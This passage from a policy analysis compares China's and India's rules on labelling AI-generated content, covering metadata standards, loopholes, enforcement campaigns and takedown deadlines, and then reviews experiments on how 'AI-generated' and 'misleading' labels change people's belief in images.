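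Article 10 also binds private people, whom the EU's labelling duty exempts. In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-made clip of a "new Maybach". The post brought congratulations and calls from "old friends" who wanted loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Wang owned a van worth less than a tenth of the car's price. The rules took effect a month later and would have required Wang to declare the clip.

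### What the labels contain

The details are in the mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, which China's market regulator published as 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). A visible label normally needs the term "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". Its form depends on the type of content:

- Text carries these words, or just a small "AI" mark, at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.
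- Pictures carry the words along an edge or in a corner, in characters at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side.
- Audio carries a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".
- Videos show the words on the opening frame for at least two seconds, in characters of the same minimum size as for pictures.
- Virtual scenes show them on the opening screen.

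Chatbots can instead display a permanent notice on the screen or beside their answers, but any file a user downloads must contain the label. A video need not repeat its label later, so cutting off the first two seconds can remove it.

The hidden label is a metadata field named "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It records whether AI made the content, which service generated it, a serial number, and the platform that last distributed it. A service can use a spare field for a digital signature that protects the record against tampering. The Measures encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* translates a question-and-answer document in which a CAC official said that watermarks in media files and hidden labels inside text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

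App stores must ask developers whether an app generates AI content and, if so, check their labelling documents. Huawei has added a dedicated check for this to its store, according to *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), a notice on the CAC's news channel, 网信中国.

### How platforms sort uploads

Platforms sort uploads into three categories, which Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, calls confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. Platforms also record the category in the file's metadata.

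| Category | Evidence | Notice beside the content | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| Possible | No hidden label, but the user declares the use of AI | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | No hidden label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

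Metadata counts for more than the uploader's word. If a user declares that content was made with AI, it is labelled only as something that "may be" AI-generated. A picture with "AI-generated" printed in its corner is labelled only as "suspected" if nobody declares it. This is partly reasonable, because users can be mistaken or lie, and anyone can add words to a photograph. But people can also forge metadata, and the standard makes the signature that protects it optional.

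The "other traces" that justify a suspicion are the weakest evidence. OCPL notes that the standard sets exact sizes for labels but no accuracy for detection, and that the non-binding guidance on detection is vague. It is also unclear how hard platforms have to look. OCPL describes detection as a duty, but Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, wrote in February 2026 that the system does not make detection mandatory and relies on users' declarations and any traces platforms identify (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, 2026). The text of Article 6 is closer to Yu's reading, because it tells platforms what to do when they detect something but sets no minimum effort.

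### Asking for a clean copy

Article 9 of the Measures lets a user ask an AI service for content without a visible label. The service may provide it if its user agreement makes clear that the user has to label the content and is responsible for how it is used. The service must also keep logs for at least six months, including who received the content. The hidden label stays in the file, and the user must declare and label the content before publishing it.

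OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose AI use but does not want a large watermark across the work. Companies have applied the provision in different ways. Dramart, a short-drama tool from TikTok's owner ByteDance, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the unmarked option. Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, gives free users marked output and sells unmarked output to subscribers.

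A dishonest user can therefore pay for a subscription, get a picture without a visible label, strip the metadata with a screenshot and post the result without declaring it. Article 9 is a loophole, but a small one, because the same user could crop the label off a free picture and avoid being logged as having requested an unlabelled copy. The 2022 provisions require AI services to verify their users' real identities, so a log entry can lead to a named person. The entry is no help if the service deletes it after six months, or if nobody can tell which service a stripped picture came from.

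### Removed labels, false labels and foreign tools

The 2022 provisions prohibited anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal a label. Article 10 of the Measures adds forging labels and supplying tools for these purposes, but it covers only "malicious" conduct. Someone who crops out a label because it looks ugly might therefore not break this prohibition, although the duty to declare the content still applies.

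Labels are easy to remove. OCPL found free removal tools on the code-sharing site GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao, and reports that some AI companies offer watermark removers that erase their own labels. Taking a screenshot, converting the format or uploading the file to a second platform can delete the metadata. Only detection software and human reviewers are then left to identify the file as AI-made. OCPL reports that commercial detectors scored 91 percent on entirely AI-made images but 55 percent on genuine images that AI had partly edited. Detectors trained on one model's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models.

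A false label can make a real recording look fake. Suppose a phone records a mayor taking a bribe, and the mayor's supporters upload the recording and declare it AI-generated. The platform would have to add a notice that it may be AI-generated. Article 10 prohibits malicious forgery and improper labelling that harms other people's rights, but the platform cannot tell at upload what the uploader's motive is.

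Content made outside China's labelling system arrives without a Chinese label. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network. As in the EU, people can also make unlabelled pictures at home with open-source models, and then no service keeps a log. In both cases the user must still declare the content when posting it, and if the user doesn't, the platform has to find traces of AI itself. OCPL concludes that stopping unlabelled content from foreign services would probably take international agreement on standards.

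### Fiction, retouched photos and human work

Unlike the EU and California rules, the Chinese Measures contain no exception for minor edits. The 2022 provisions count image enhancement and restoration as deep synthesis. Article 17 requires a visible label on some edits only if they significantly change the content or a person's identifying features. The hidden label has no such threshold, however, and the platform turns it into a visible notice at upload. The metadata also has no field for the kind or amount of editing. A sharpened family photograph could therefore carry the same notice as a fake, as it could in the EU if a cautious provider marked every edit. How often this happens depends on how broadly each service reads "generated or synthesised", since the Measures do not set a minimum.

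Openly fictional works must be labelled too. The Measures give way to separate rules on publishing, film and art, so regulators could have treated fiction more lightly. But in September 2026 the broadcasting regulator, having just listed dramas and cartoons among the programmes that use AI, announced that every programme made with it must carry a label, 财联社's *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* (2026) reported. Nobody mistakes a cartoon for a recording, so labelling one does not protect viewers from a false belief. Viewers who see the same label on cartoons, sharpened snapshots and fake disasters also learn little about which of them to distrust.

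Wrongly flagging human work is more serious. Users of Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) and Weibo complain that the platforms flag posts they wrote themselves in a popular format, and OCPL reports that illustrators have begun to livestream their drawing to prove they did it by hand. In November 2026 the Beijing Internet Court disclosed that a user had sued a platform for treating original work as unlabelled AI content, according to 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026). The same report notes that platforms may limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, take it down or restrict the account, so a wrong guess can do a creator much more harm than an unwanted notice would. The Measures contain no procedure for contesting a "suspected" label. Since the platform also writes its suspicion into the metadata, the mistake can remain when the file is shared. OCPL adds that wrong flags push honest users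 to look for ways around detection, which makes detection worse for everyone.

### The regulator's case for traceability

Yu's article defends the system by pointing to purposes that a test of appearance would serve less well. He writes that labels should show which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. This information, he argues, helps settle questions of intellectual property, expose forged evidence in court and stop people who abuse refunds in online shopping. For example, a buyer might seek a refund by sending a shop an AI-made photograph of a cracked cup. A rule about confusing the public might not cover the photograph, because only the shop sees it, but a record of origin in the file would show that AI made it.

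A production test is also easier to apply to large numbers of files, because a service can automatically record that it generated a file. Yu stresses that the designers kept costs down for small websites by choosing metadata over watermarks and by recording only the last platform that distributed a file. But these choices make files harder to trace. A buyer can photograph the screen to get a copy without the metadata, and investigators cannot follow a file through the earlier platforms.

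By Yu's count, the chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek and other major services had labelled more than 150 billion items four months after the rules took effect. Platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items, about one for every 680 labelled, presumably because most labelled items are chatbot answers that nobody posts. These figures are evidence that large companies complied, but they don't measure whether fewer people were deceived. Yu also cites a survey in which 76.4 percent of internet users had noticed more labels and 60 percent found them effective. The secretariat of the committee that issued guidance for the system ran the survey one month after the rules took effect.

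Yu does not discuss the political uses of traceability. The 2022 provisions prohibit using deep synthesis to "harm the image of the nation", and real-name registration connects each file's record to a person. A hidden label that identifies a refund cheat can also identify the maker of a satirical clip.

### Staged videos without AI

In May 2026 the CAC extended compulsory labelling beyond AI content, on the grounds that staged scenes also mislead people. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), anyone who uploads a short video must now first choose a label from a list: fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, or "no label required", which viewers do not see.

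For short videos, this closes the gap that lets the mayor's impersonator avoid an AI-only rule. An actor's performance filmed on a phone needs the label for fiction. In July the regulator published examples of accounts it had silenced or closed, and none of the descriptions mentions AI. *短视频内容标注不规范？* (崔, 2026) lists people who dressed as delivery riders and staged scenes of a single father bringing a child along while he worked, and others who invented a story about a Bentley driver rescuing stranded newlyweds.

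An AI-made comic sketch that advertises noodles fits three of the labels, but the uploader can choose only one. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can also choose "no label required". 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) reported that when reporters tested twelve platforms in June, ten required them to choose from the list, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let them publish without choosing.

### Enforcement

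The first large action that the CAC disclosed came in February 2026, five months after the Measures took effect. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) reports that it covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) describes invented incidents and impersonations of public figures among the violations, which means that many of the accounts had deceived people as well as omitted a label. Around the same time, Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* reported that Xiaohongshu would show unlabelled AI posts to fewer people.

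In April the CAC announced measures against three ByteDance products that generate content, for failing to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut, the character app Catbox, and Dreamina. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

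Larger totals followed, including those in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), but most of them mix labelling with other offences.

| Announced in 2026 | What the action covered | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content, much of it deceptive | over 543,000 | 13,421 | TechNode |
| May | Illegal short videos since January, including staged ones | over 520,000 | over 68,000 | Xinhua |
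| 6 July | AI misuse: unregistered models, data poisoning, weak filters, poor labelling | over 6 million | over 26,000 | 网信中国 |
| 10 July | Short videos that broke the labelling rules | over 241,000 | over 21,000 | 崔 |
| September | AI misuse: false information, vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | Xinhua |

Only the figures from February and 10 July are mainly about labels. In the July campaign, platforms also corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, over five times as often as they removed a video. Most people who left out a label therefore probably just had one added.

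The 241,000 videos that platforms removed in about two months equal less than 0.2 percent of what people in China upload in a single day, which OCPL estimates at over 130 million videos. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that China produced more than 2 billion AI-made audio and video clips in 2025, fourteen times as many as in 2024. In early June the study still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu. It suggests that regulators accept some failure and use repeated campaigns as a deterrent.

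When a fake causes alarm, the police step in and the missing label matters less. In November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of AI-made rumours. In one, a user surnamed Ma had posted a fabricated video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing as people fled. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reported that police had taken criminal compulsory measures, a category that includes detention and bail. The police cited the panic and disorder the video had caused.

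## India: synthetic media that appears real

India tightened its test for realistic content, whereas China dropped its test of confusion for content that people publish. In October 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed labels for nearly any authentic-looking content that someone had created or altered with a computer. The rules it adopted in February 2026 cover only pictures, sound and video that could pass for a real person or event.

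India has no separate AI law. The ministry added the new provisions to the Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules). These rules bind intermediaries, which are services that store or pass on other people's content, such as social networks and web hosts. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries a "safe harbour", an immunity from liability for what their users post. An intermediary that breaks the IT Rules can lose this immunity, and a court can then hold it liable, along with the user, for an unlawful post.

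### The draft of October 2025

MeitY's draft, published on 22 October 2025, defined "synthetically generated information" as any information created or altered "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", as quoted by IIPRD, an intellectual property consultancy. The ministry's explanatory note cited the growing misuse of deepfakes to spread misinformation, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

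Under the Indian draft, content had to meet both a production test and an appearance test, but nearly all content would have met both. People make most of what they post with a phone or computer, and honest photographs appear authentic too. The EU's definition avoids this problem with the word "falsely", which the Indian draft lacked. Tattle (2025), an Indian civic-technology group, warned that the draft could cover a photo with adjusted brightness, a social media filter, a remix and a text corrected with an AI spell-checker.

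The draft also required the label to cover at least 10 percent of the visual display or last for at least 10 percent of an audio file's duration. A one-minute voice message would have needed six seconds of disclosure. A full-width label on a picture would have taken up a tenth of its height, even if the user had only increased the contrast.

### The four parts of the final definition

MeitY formally published the final amendment as law on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm JSA, sets out the new definition almost in full. Content is synthetically generated information only if it meets all four parts of that definition.

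India's rules cover only audio, visual or audio-visual content. An AI-written article with invented quotations from a mayor needs no label in India, although it would need one in the EU if nobody had reviewed it. Industry bodies, including the software association Nasscom, had complained that the draft was too broad, and JSA thinks the ministry probably narrowed the definition in response. Leaving out text exempts a great deal of harmless AI-assisted writing, but it also creates a loophole that the government seems to recognise. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, named synthetic text among the threats when he defended the rules in Parliament in August.

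Someone must also have "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" the content with a computer resource. The definition does not mention AI, and Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) notes that it is technology-neutral. Unlike the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, it can therefore cover a genuine speech re-edited with ordinary software, such as the most influential clip of India's 2024 election campaign.

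It is less clear whether the wording covers the mayor's impersonator. Phones process footage with algorithms, so a literal reading might cover the impersonator's video, but it would also cover every holiday video. In the ministry's plain-language explanation, reproduced on the government portal Vikaspedia as *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, the term refers to synthetic media that may deceive viewers into thinking it is genuine. That reading excludes footage of a real performance.

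The third part keeps the draft's appearance test with slightly longer wording, requiring the content to appear "real, authentic or true". The fourth part is new and narrows the rule most. The content must portray an individual or event in a way that is, or that people are likely to perceive as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", so an AI-drawn cartoon of the mayor does not meet this test.

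The fourth part does not require the person to exist, so its plain wording covers an invented eyewitness. The European Commission had to stretch the word "existing" to reach the same result. But the Indian definition covers only individuals and events, while the EU's also covers objects and places. An AI picture that makes a used car look flawless is therefore probably outside the Indian definition.

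The definition also doesn't specify whose perception counts. The Commission tells deployers to consider children and elderly people, but Indian platforms have no such instruction and must decide for themselves how gullible to assume viewers are.

The table applies the wording of both versions to several examples. Courts may read some of them differently.

| Content | October 2025 draft | Final rules |
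|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video of a mayor announcing a false closing time for the polls | label | block |
| Genuine speech recut with ordinary software to reverse its meaning | label | block |
| Impersonator filmed on a phone | unclear | probably not covered |
| Realistic AI newsreader who resembles nobody, reading accurate news | label | probably label |
| AI-written news article | label | not covered |
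| Genuine speech, AI removed the noise | label | not covered |
| AI picture of a flawless used car, with no people | label | probably not covered |
| AI cartoon of the mayor | not covered | not covered |

### Editing, teaching and design

The final rules contain three exclusions that the draft lacked. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially distort the substance or meaning of the original. The second covers the good-faith preparation of documents, teaching and research materials, and illustrative, hypothetical or template-based content. It would probably cover an architect's realistic picture of people walking through a planned station. The third covers tools that only improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, for example by adding subtitles.

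Like the European Commission's test for standard edits, the editing exclusion depends on meaning, which software cannot easily judge. It also requires "good faith", and a platform cannot tell the maker's intentions from the file. India avoids part of this difficulty because its rules cover an edited picture only if it also appears real, so a platform can ignore how somebody edited a drawing.

The exclusion for documents does not apply if the result is a false document or false electronic record. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the ministry's FAQs say that fake certificates, official letters and identity papers are unlawful synthetic content. The definition, read strictly, might not cover all of these. A forged identity card carries a portrait, but a forged degree certificate shows neither a person nor an event. Forgery is illegal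 anyway, so the gap matters mostly to platforms deciding what their filters must catch.

### Labelling or blocking

The draft was mainly about disclosure. The final rules divide synthetic content into material that intermediaries must label and material that they must keep off their services altogether. They must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing synthetic content that breaks the law, and the rules name four categories:

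- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images without consent, and content that is obscene, vulgar, indecent or invades someone's privacy;
- false documents and false electronic records;
- content about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- false portrayals of a person or real event that misrepresent identity, voice, conduct or statements in a way likely to deceive.

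Everything else that meets the definition needs a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. The ministry abandoned the 10 percent rule and leaves the label's size and design to the intermediary. As far as technically feasible, intermediaries must also embed permanent metadata or a similar record, with a unique identifier for the computer resource that made or changed the content. They may not offer users a way to remove the label or the record. Screenshots strip this metadata too, so the requirement can't guarantee a permanent record.

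The last category on the list overlaps heavily with the definition of synthetic content. Content qualifies as synthetic only if it could pass for a real person or event, and much of that content is likely to deceive. The category also requires a false portrayal, which leaves content such as a company's AI presenter or a voice clone reading its owner's own words to be labelled rather than blocked. It is unclear whether a prominent label can take a fake speech out of the category by making it unlikely to deceive. The answer determines whether a satirist may publish a labelled parody or the platform has to block it.

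Before publishing an upload, platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with suitable technical measures and label the upload if it turns out to be synthetic. This duty is firmer than China's, which leaves unclear how hard platforms must look for synthetic media. It also covers uploads by private individuals, whom the EU exempts from labelling, because platforms must ask every uploader.

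A large platform fails in its duties if it "knowingly" permits unlabelled or prohibited synthetic content. Nishith Desai Associates notes that the rules do not define "knowingly" or explain whether a platform could lose its immunity if it honestly fails to detect such content. The firm expects cautious platforms to label too much, leading users to ignore the labels.

The draft applied only to services that people use to create synthetic content. The final version adds services that people use to publish or send it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage. The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas could not say in its *Summary Note* (2026) whether the duties cover large language models. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot is an intermediary depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs.

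### Three hours

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content. An intermediary now has three hours instead of 36 to take down unlawful content after a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. It has two hours instead of 24 when individuals complain about nudity or impersonation involving themselves, including morphed images. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas point out that the shorter deadlines apply to all content, synthetic or not, and that they were not in the October draft, so the public had no chance to comment on them.

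*MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials argue 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. The argument is strong for the false announcement about polling stations. If the video went up on the morning of the vote, a platform could have met the old deadline and still left it online until after the polls closed.

The immunity rules favour removal. An intermediary that ignores a notice risks losing its safe harbour, while the amendment states that removing content in compliance with the rules does not endanger that protection. Suppose wrongly removing a lawful clip costs a platform 100 rupees in lost advertising and annoyed users, and wrongly leaving up an unlawful one costs it 100,000 rupees in court. The platform saves money by removing any clip with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being unlawful. With more time to review, it could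 identify some of the lawful clips, but the new deadline takes most of that time away.

Satire is particularly at risk under the rules, which have no counterpart to the EU's lighter labelling requirement for evidently satirical works. Nishith Desai Associates think an obvious parody may fall outside the definition but call satire, re-enactments and embellished stories a grey area. A politician whose cloned voice appears in a sketch can complain of impersonation, and the platform must decide within two hours whether to remove the sketch. The rules also provide for the platform to disclose the user's identity to a victim who complains, where the law requires it, so an anonymous satirist risks being identified as well as losing the video.

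Companies objected to the cost of the rules and how quickly they were introduced. *Trust Traceability and Transparency* (2026), from the American Chamber of Commerce in India (AMCHAM India), calls the rules' intent sound but says that several provisions raise operational and legal questions. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, the ministry replaced a faulty reference to the code of criminal procedure (MeitY, 2026).

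### Copies of removed posts

Under the IT Rules, large platforms were previously expected to "endeavour" to use automated tools. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) explains that rule 4(4) now obliges them to find and block anything "exactly identical" to content they have already removed under an official notice. This duty applies whether or not the post is synthetic, looks real or did any harm. If a platform wrongly removes a post within the three-hour deadline, the filter will also block every identical copy.

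Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes the rise to automatic detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. The figure includes all kinds of content, so it does not show how much synthetic media Meta removed under the new rules.

On 25 November Manu Jain, who heads social media for the Indian Youth Congress, the main opposition party's youth wing, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the matching rule. Jain's petition lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta had blocked in India, all with the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Meta's filter may have blocked these posts because it matches the photograph alone. If officials once had a post removed that contained a widely used portrait of Gandhi, later posts with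 the same portrait would match it even if their captions were harmless. Someone who wants to repost an unlawful fake can crop it slightly so that the copy is no longer exactly identical.

Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027. The legal news site LiveLaw has also challenged the rule, after Instagram took down its reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the Delhi High Court issued notice in that case on 19 November. Instagram's automated systems also restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October. Hand-drawn cartoons do not appear real, so the new definition would not cover them. General takedown systems may therefore threaten satire more than the rules on synthetic media do.

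In a separate case, the comedian Kunal Kamra has challenged an amendment on content blocking and Sahyog, the portal through which officials send the notices that start the process, in the Bombay High Court, which in July gave the government until the 29th to reply (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). The Supreme Court upheld the government's older blocking power in 2015 because the law limited it to narrow grounds and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard. Sinha argues that the notices bypass those safeguards, since officials can send them about content that is unlawful under any statute. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026.

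### More drafts in 2026

Soon after dropping the fixed label size, the ministry proposed on 21 April 2026 that the label stay clearly visible for the whole length of the content, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). Unlike China's two-second notice, a continuous label would remain after the content is trimmed, but it would also cover part of every frame in a film scene that was not meant to deceive anyone.

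The proposal joined a draft of 30 March that would require platforms to comply with the ministry's written advisories, directions and codes of practice to keep safe harbour. The directions would have to cite a legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the rules. Critics objected that platforms could lose their immunity for ignoring instructions that neither Parliament nor a court had examined. Under the draft, the ministry might need only a new advisory to change what triggers the labelling requirement. In August an official said the ministry might adopt the compliance requirement separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

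In November the government asked streaming services and news sites to take more care with AI-generated content and to time-stamp visuals (Hindustan Times, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*, 2026). Time stamps help against old footage presented as new, which the definition of synthetic content does not cover because the footage is unaltered.

### Existing law and evidence of harm

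In November 2025, between the draft and the final amendment, the same ministry published a general policy that favours a different kind of trigger. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rest on seven principles, one of them "Innovation over Restraint". The drafting committee concluded that existing laws can deal with a substantial portion of AI's risks, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). It preferred those laws to a new AI Act for now and recommended an India-specific framework that assesses risk from empirical evidence of harm, as JSA (2025) reports.

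Existing Indian law can cover some deepfakes without defining synthetic media. For example, courts order the removal of clips that exploit a celebrity's face or voice. These orders require a person whose rights the clip infringes. The February amendment applies earlier, when a user uploads a file, before anyone else has seen it, and it requires a label even if the clip could not hurt anyone.

The ministry can answer that it amended existing rules and did not create an AI Act. Its secretary, S. Krishnan, had described a strategy of consulting widely and strengthening existing laws, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines*. Nishith Desai Associates also consider the amendment consistent with the government's preference for targeted measures. This answer is persuasive about the choice of legal instrument but less persuasive about evidence of harm, because the labelling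 duty applies without any such evidence. The blocking categories come closer to the guidelines, since one of them covers only false portrayals that are likely to deceive. The guidelines also recommend graded liability, whereas the safe harbour gives a platform either full immunity for a user's post or none.

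## What labels do to readers: experiments with "AI-generated" and "misleading"

India, China and the EU all require notices on some AI content, and assume that the notices help people judge what they see. Whether they do depends partly on how people interpret the words. "AI-generated" describes how content was made, but a reader who takes it to mean "misleading" will distrust a true story because its illustration was made with AI.

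Viewers in the EU and China see labels with much the same wording, which also does not tell them whether a picture had to look real to be labelled.

### Labels on images known to mislead

Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. They registered their hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting data. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some posts had a label under the image and others had none. Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated, distracting task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

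The October experiment, with 3,223 people and 14 images, compared four labels modelled on wording from platforms and policy proposals. They were headed "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False". The "False" label added that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the post.

In December the researchers built the labels from separate parts to measure what each part contributed. The label could describe the image as generated with AI, describe it as edited or digitally altered, or leave out the process. It could also include or omit a warning that the image "could mislead people". This 3×2 design gave six combinations, and the one with neither part was the unlabelled post. The experiment had 4,356 participants and 29 images.

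The table shows how much each label changed belief, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average, and a label that lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations moves the average viewer to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

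| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI-Generated | −0.14 |
| October 2023 | Artificial | about −0.20 |
| October 2023 | False | −0.23 |
| October 2023 | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| December 2023 | Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 |
| December 2023 | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
| December 2023 | Generated using AI | about −0.23 |
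| December 2023 | Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| December 2023 | Generated using AI, and could mislead | −0.34 |

Every label lowered belief slightly. In October, the AI label had the smallest effect, and chance would not easily explain the gap between it and "Manipulated". In December, however, the AI wording alone lowered belief about as much as the explicit warning.

Combining the AI wording with the warning helped, but belief fell by 0.34 rather than the roughly 0.44 expected if the two effects had added up. For belief, this shortfall could be due to chance, but it was clearer when participants rated how credible the image itself was. One likely reason is that a reader who learns that AI made a supposed news photograph already knows most of what the warning would add.

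The AI label had much less effect on people's stated willingness to share the post, which changed by −0.04 standard deviations in October and −0.07 in December. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. The other three labels tested in October did reduce willingness to share. People also share posts because they are funny or outrageous, so a drop in belief need not lead to less sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that this result is fine for a label meant only to inform, but not for one meant to stop false pictures from spreading.

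Participants also rated how much each label helped them understand whether the content was true or false. In October they rated the AI label less helpful than the other three labels. In December they rated it more helpful than the label warning that the image could mislead, by 0.21 standard deviations. People were evidently willing to treat a label about how an image was made as information about whether it was true. They were right to in these experiments, because every image was both AI-made and misleading, but this meant the researchers could not test how people read the label when an AI-made image illustrates something true.

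### Pictures without a label

No rule reaches every fake, so it also matters how labels affect the pictures that don't have them. Research on fact-checking found that warnings on some false headlines made readers more inclined to believe the false headlines without one. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels have the same effect on unlabelled pictures, which they call an implied authenticity effect.

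In April 2025, the researchers showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six contained images generated or altered with AI, and six contained genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels. In a second group, three of the six AI images carried the label "AI-generated", and in a third group, three carried the label "Misleading". For each post, participants rated whether the event in the picture had really taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

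Both labels lowered the rating by about 0.09 points, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations, so the warning did no better than the description of process. But people shown "Misleading" also read in smaller print that AI had generated the media, so the comparison tests the headline more than the content. Pawelczyk and colleagues think that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and pay little attention to its exact wording.

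People who had been shown labels rated the unlabelled pictures 0.019 points higher than the group without labels did, a difference about a fifth the size of the direct effect. Suppose that, under a rule with loopholes, platforms label 60 of 100 misleading posts, close to the share of uploads they labelled in the tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Belief falls by 0.09 points for each labelled post and rises by 0.019 points for each of the other 40, so the total falls by about 4.6 points. If platforms label only ten, the total rises by about 0.8 points. The break-even point is around 17 labelled posts.

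This estimate assumes that the spillover stays the same regardless of how many posts carry labels, which nobody has tested. It also depends on which unlabelled pictures gain. The increase was 0.024 points for genuine photographs, a welcome effect, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. With the lower figure, the break-even point falls to about 11% of posts.

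The hundred posts must also include fakes made without AI, such as the mayor's impersonator or the recut speech. Under a purely process-based rule, these are always among the posts that stand to gain. The most harmful AI fakes may be too, since deceivers have the most reason to avoid labels.

Marking genuine pictures could offset the effect. In the earlier research on headlines, "Verified" labels on true stories largely removed the extra belief in unmarked ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. California's rule for cameras and phones could supply the records needed for such labels from 2028.

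### True claims with AI pictures

A more demanding test varies both whether the claim is true and whether the image was made by AI or a human. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 1,354 people, about half of them in the United States and half in the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 posts, six for each combination of claim and image. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and for the last group the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts.

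The labels had four different results:

- People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often, 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without.
- They believed true claims with AI images less.
- They fell for false claims with human-made images more often.
- Their judgement of true claims with human-made images did not change.

Participants who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw none. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that labels brought no improvement. Labels did help people judge AI-made fakes, but they also led to more errors on other posts. The researchers had considered that labels might make people think harder about every post. Instead, participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, taking "AI" to mean "false" and no label to mean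 "true".

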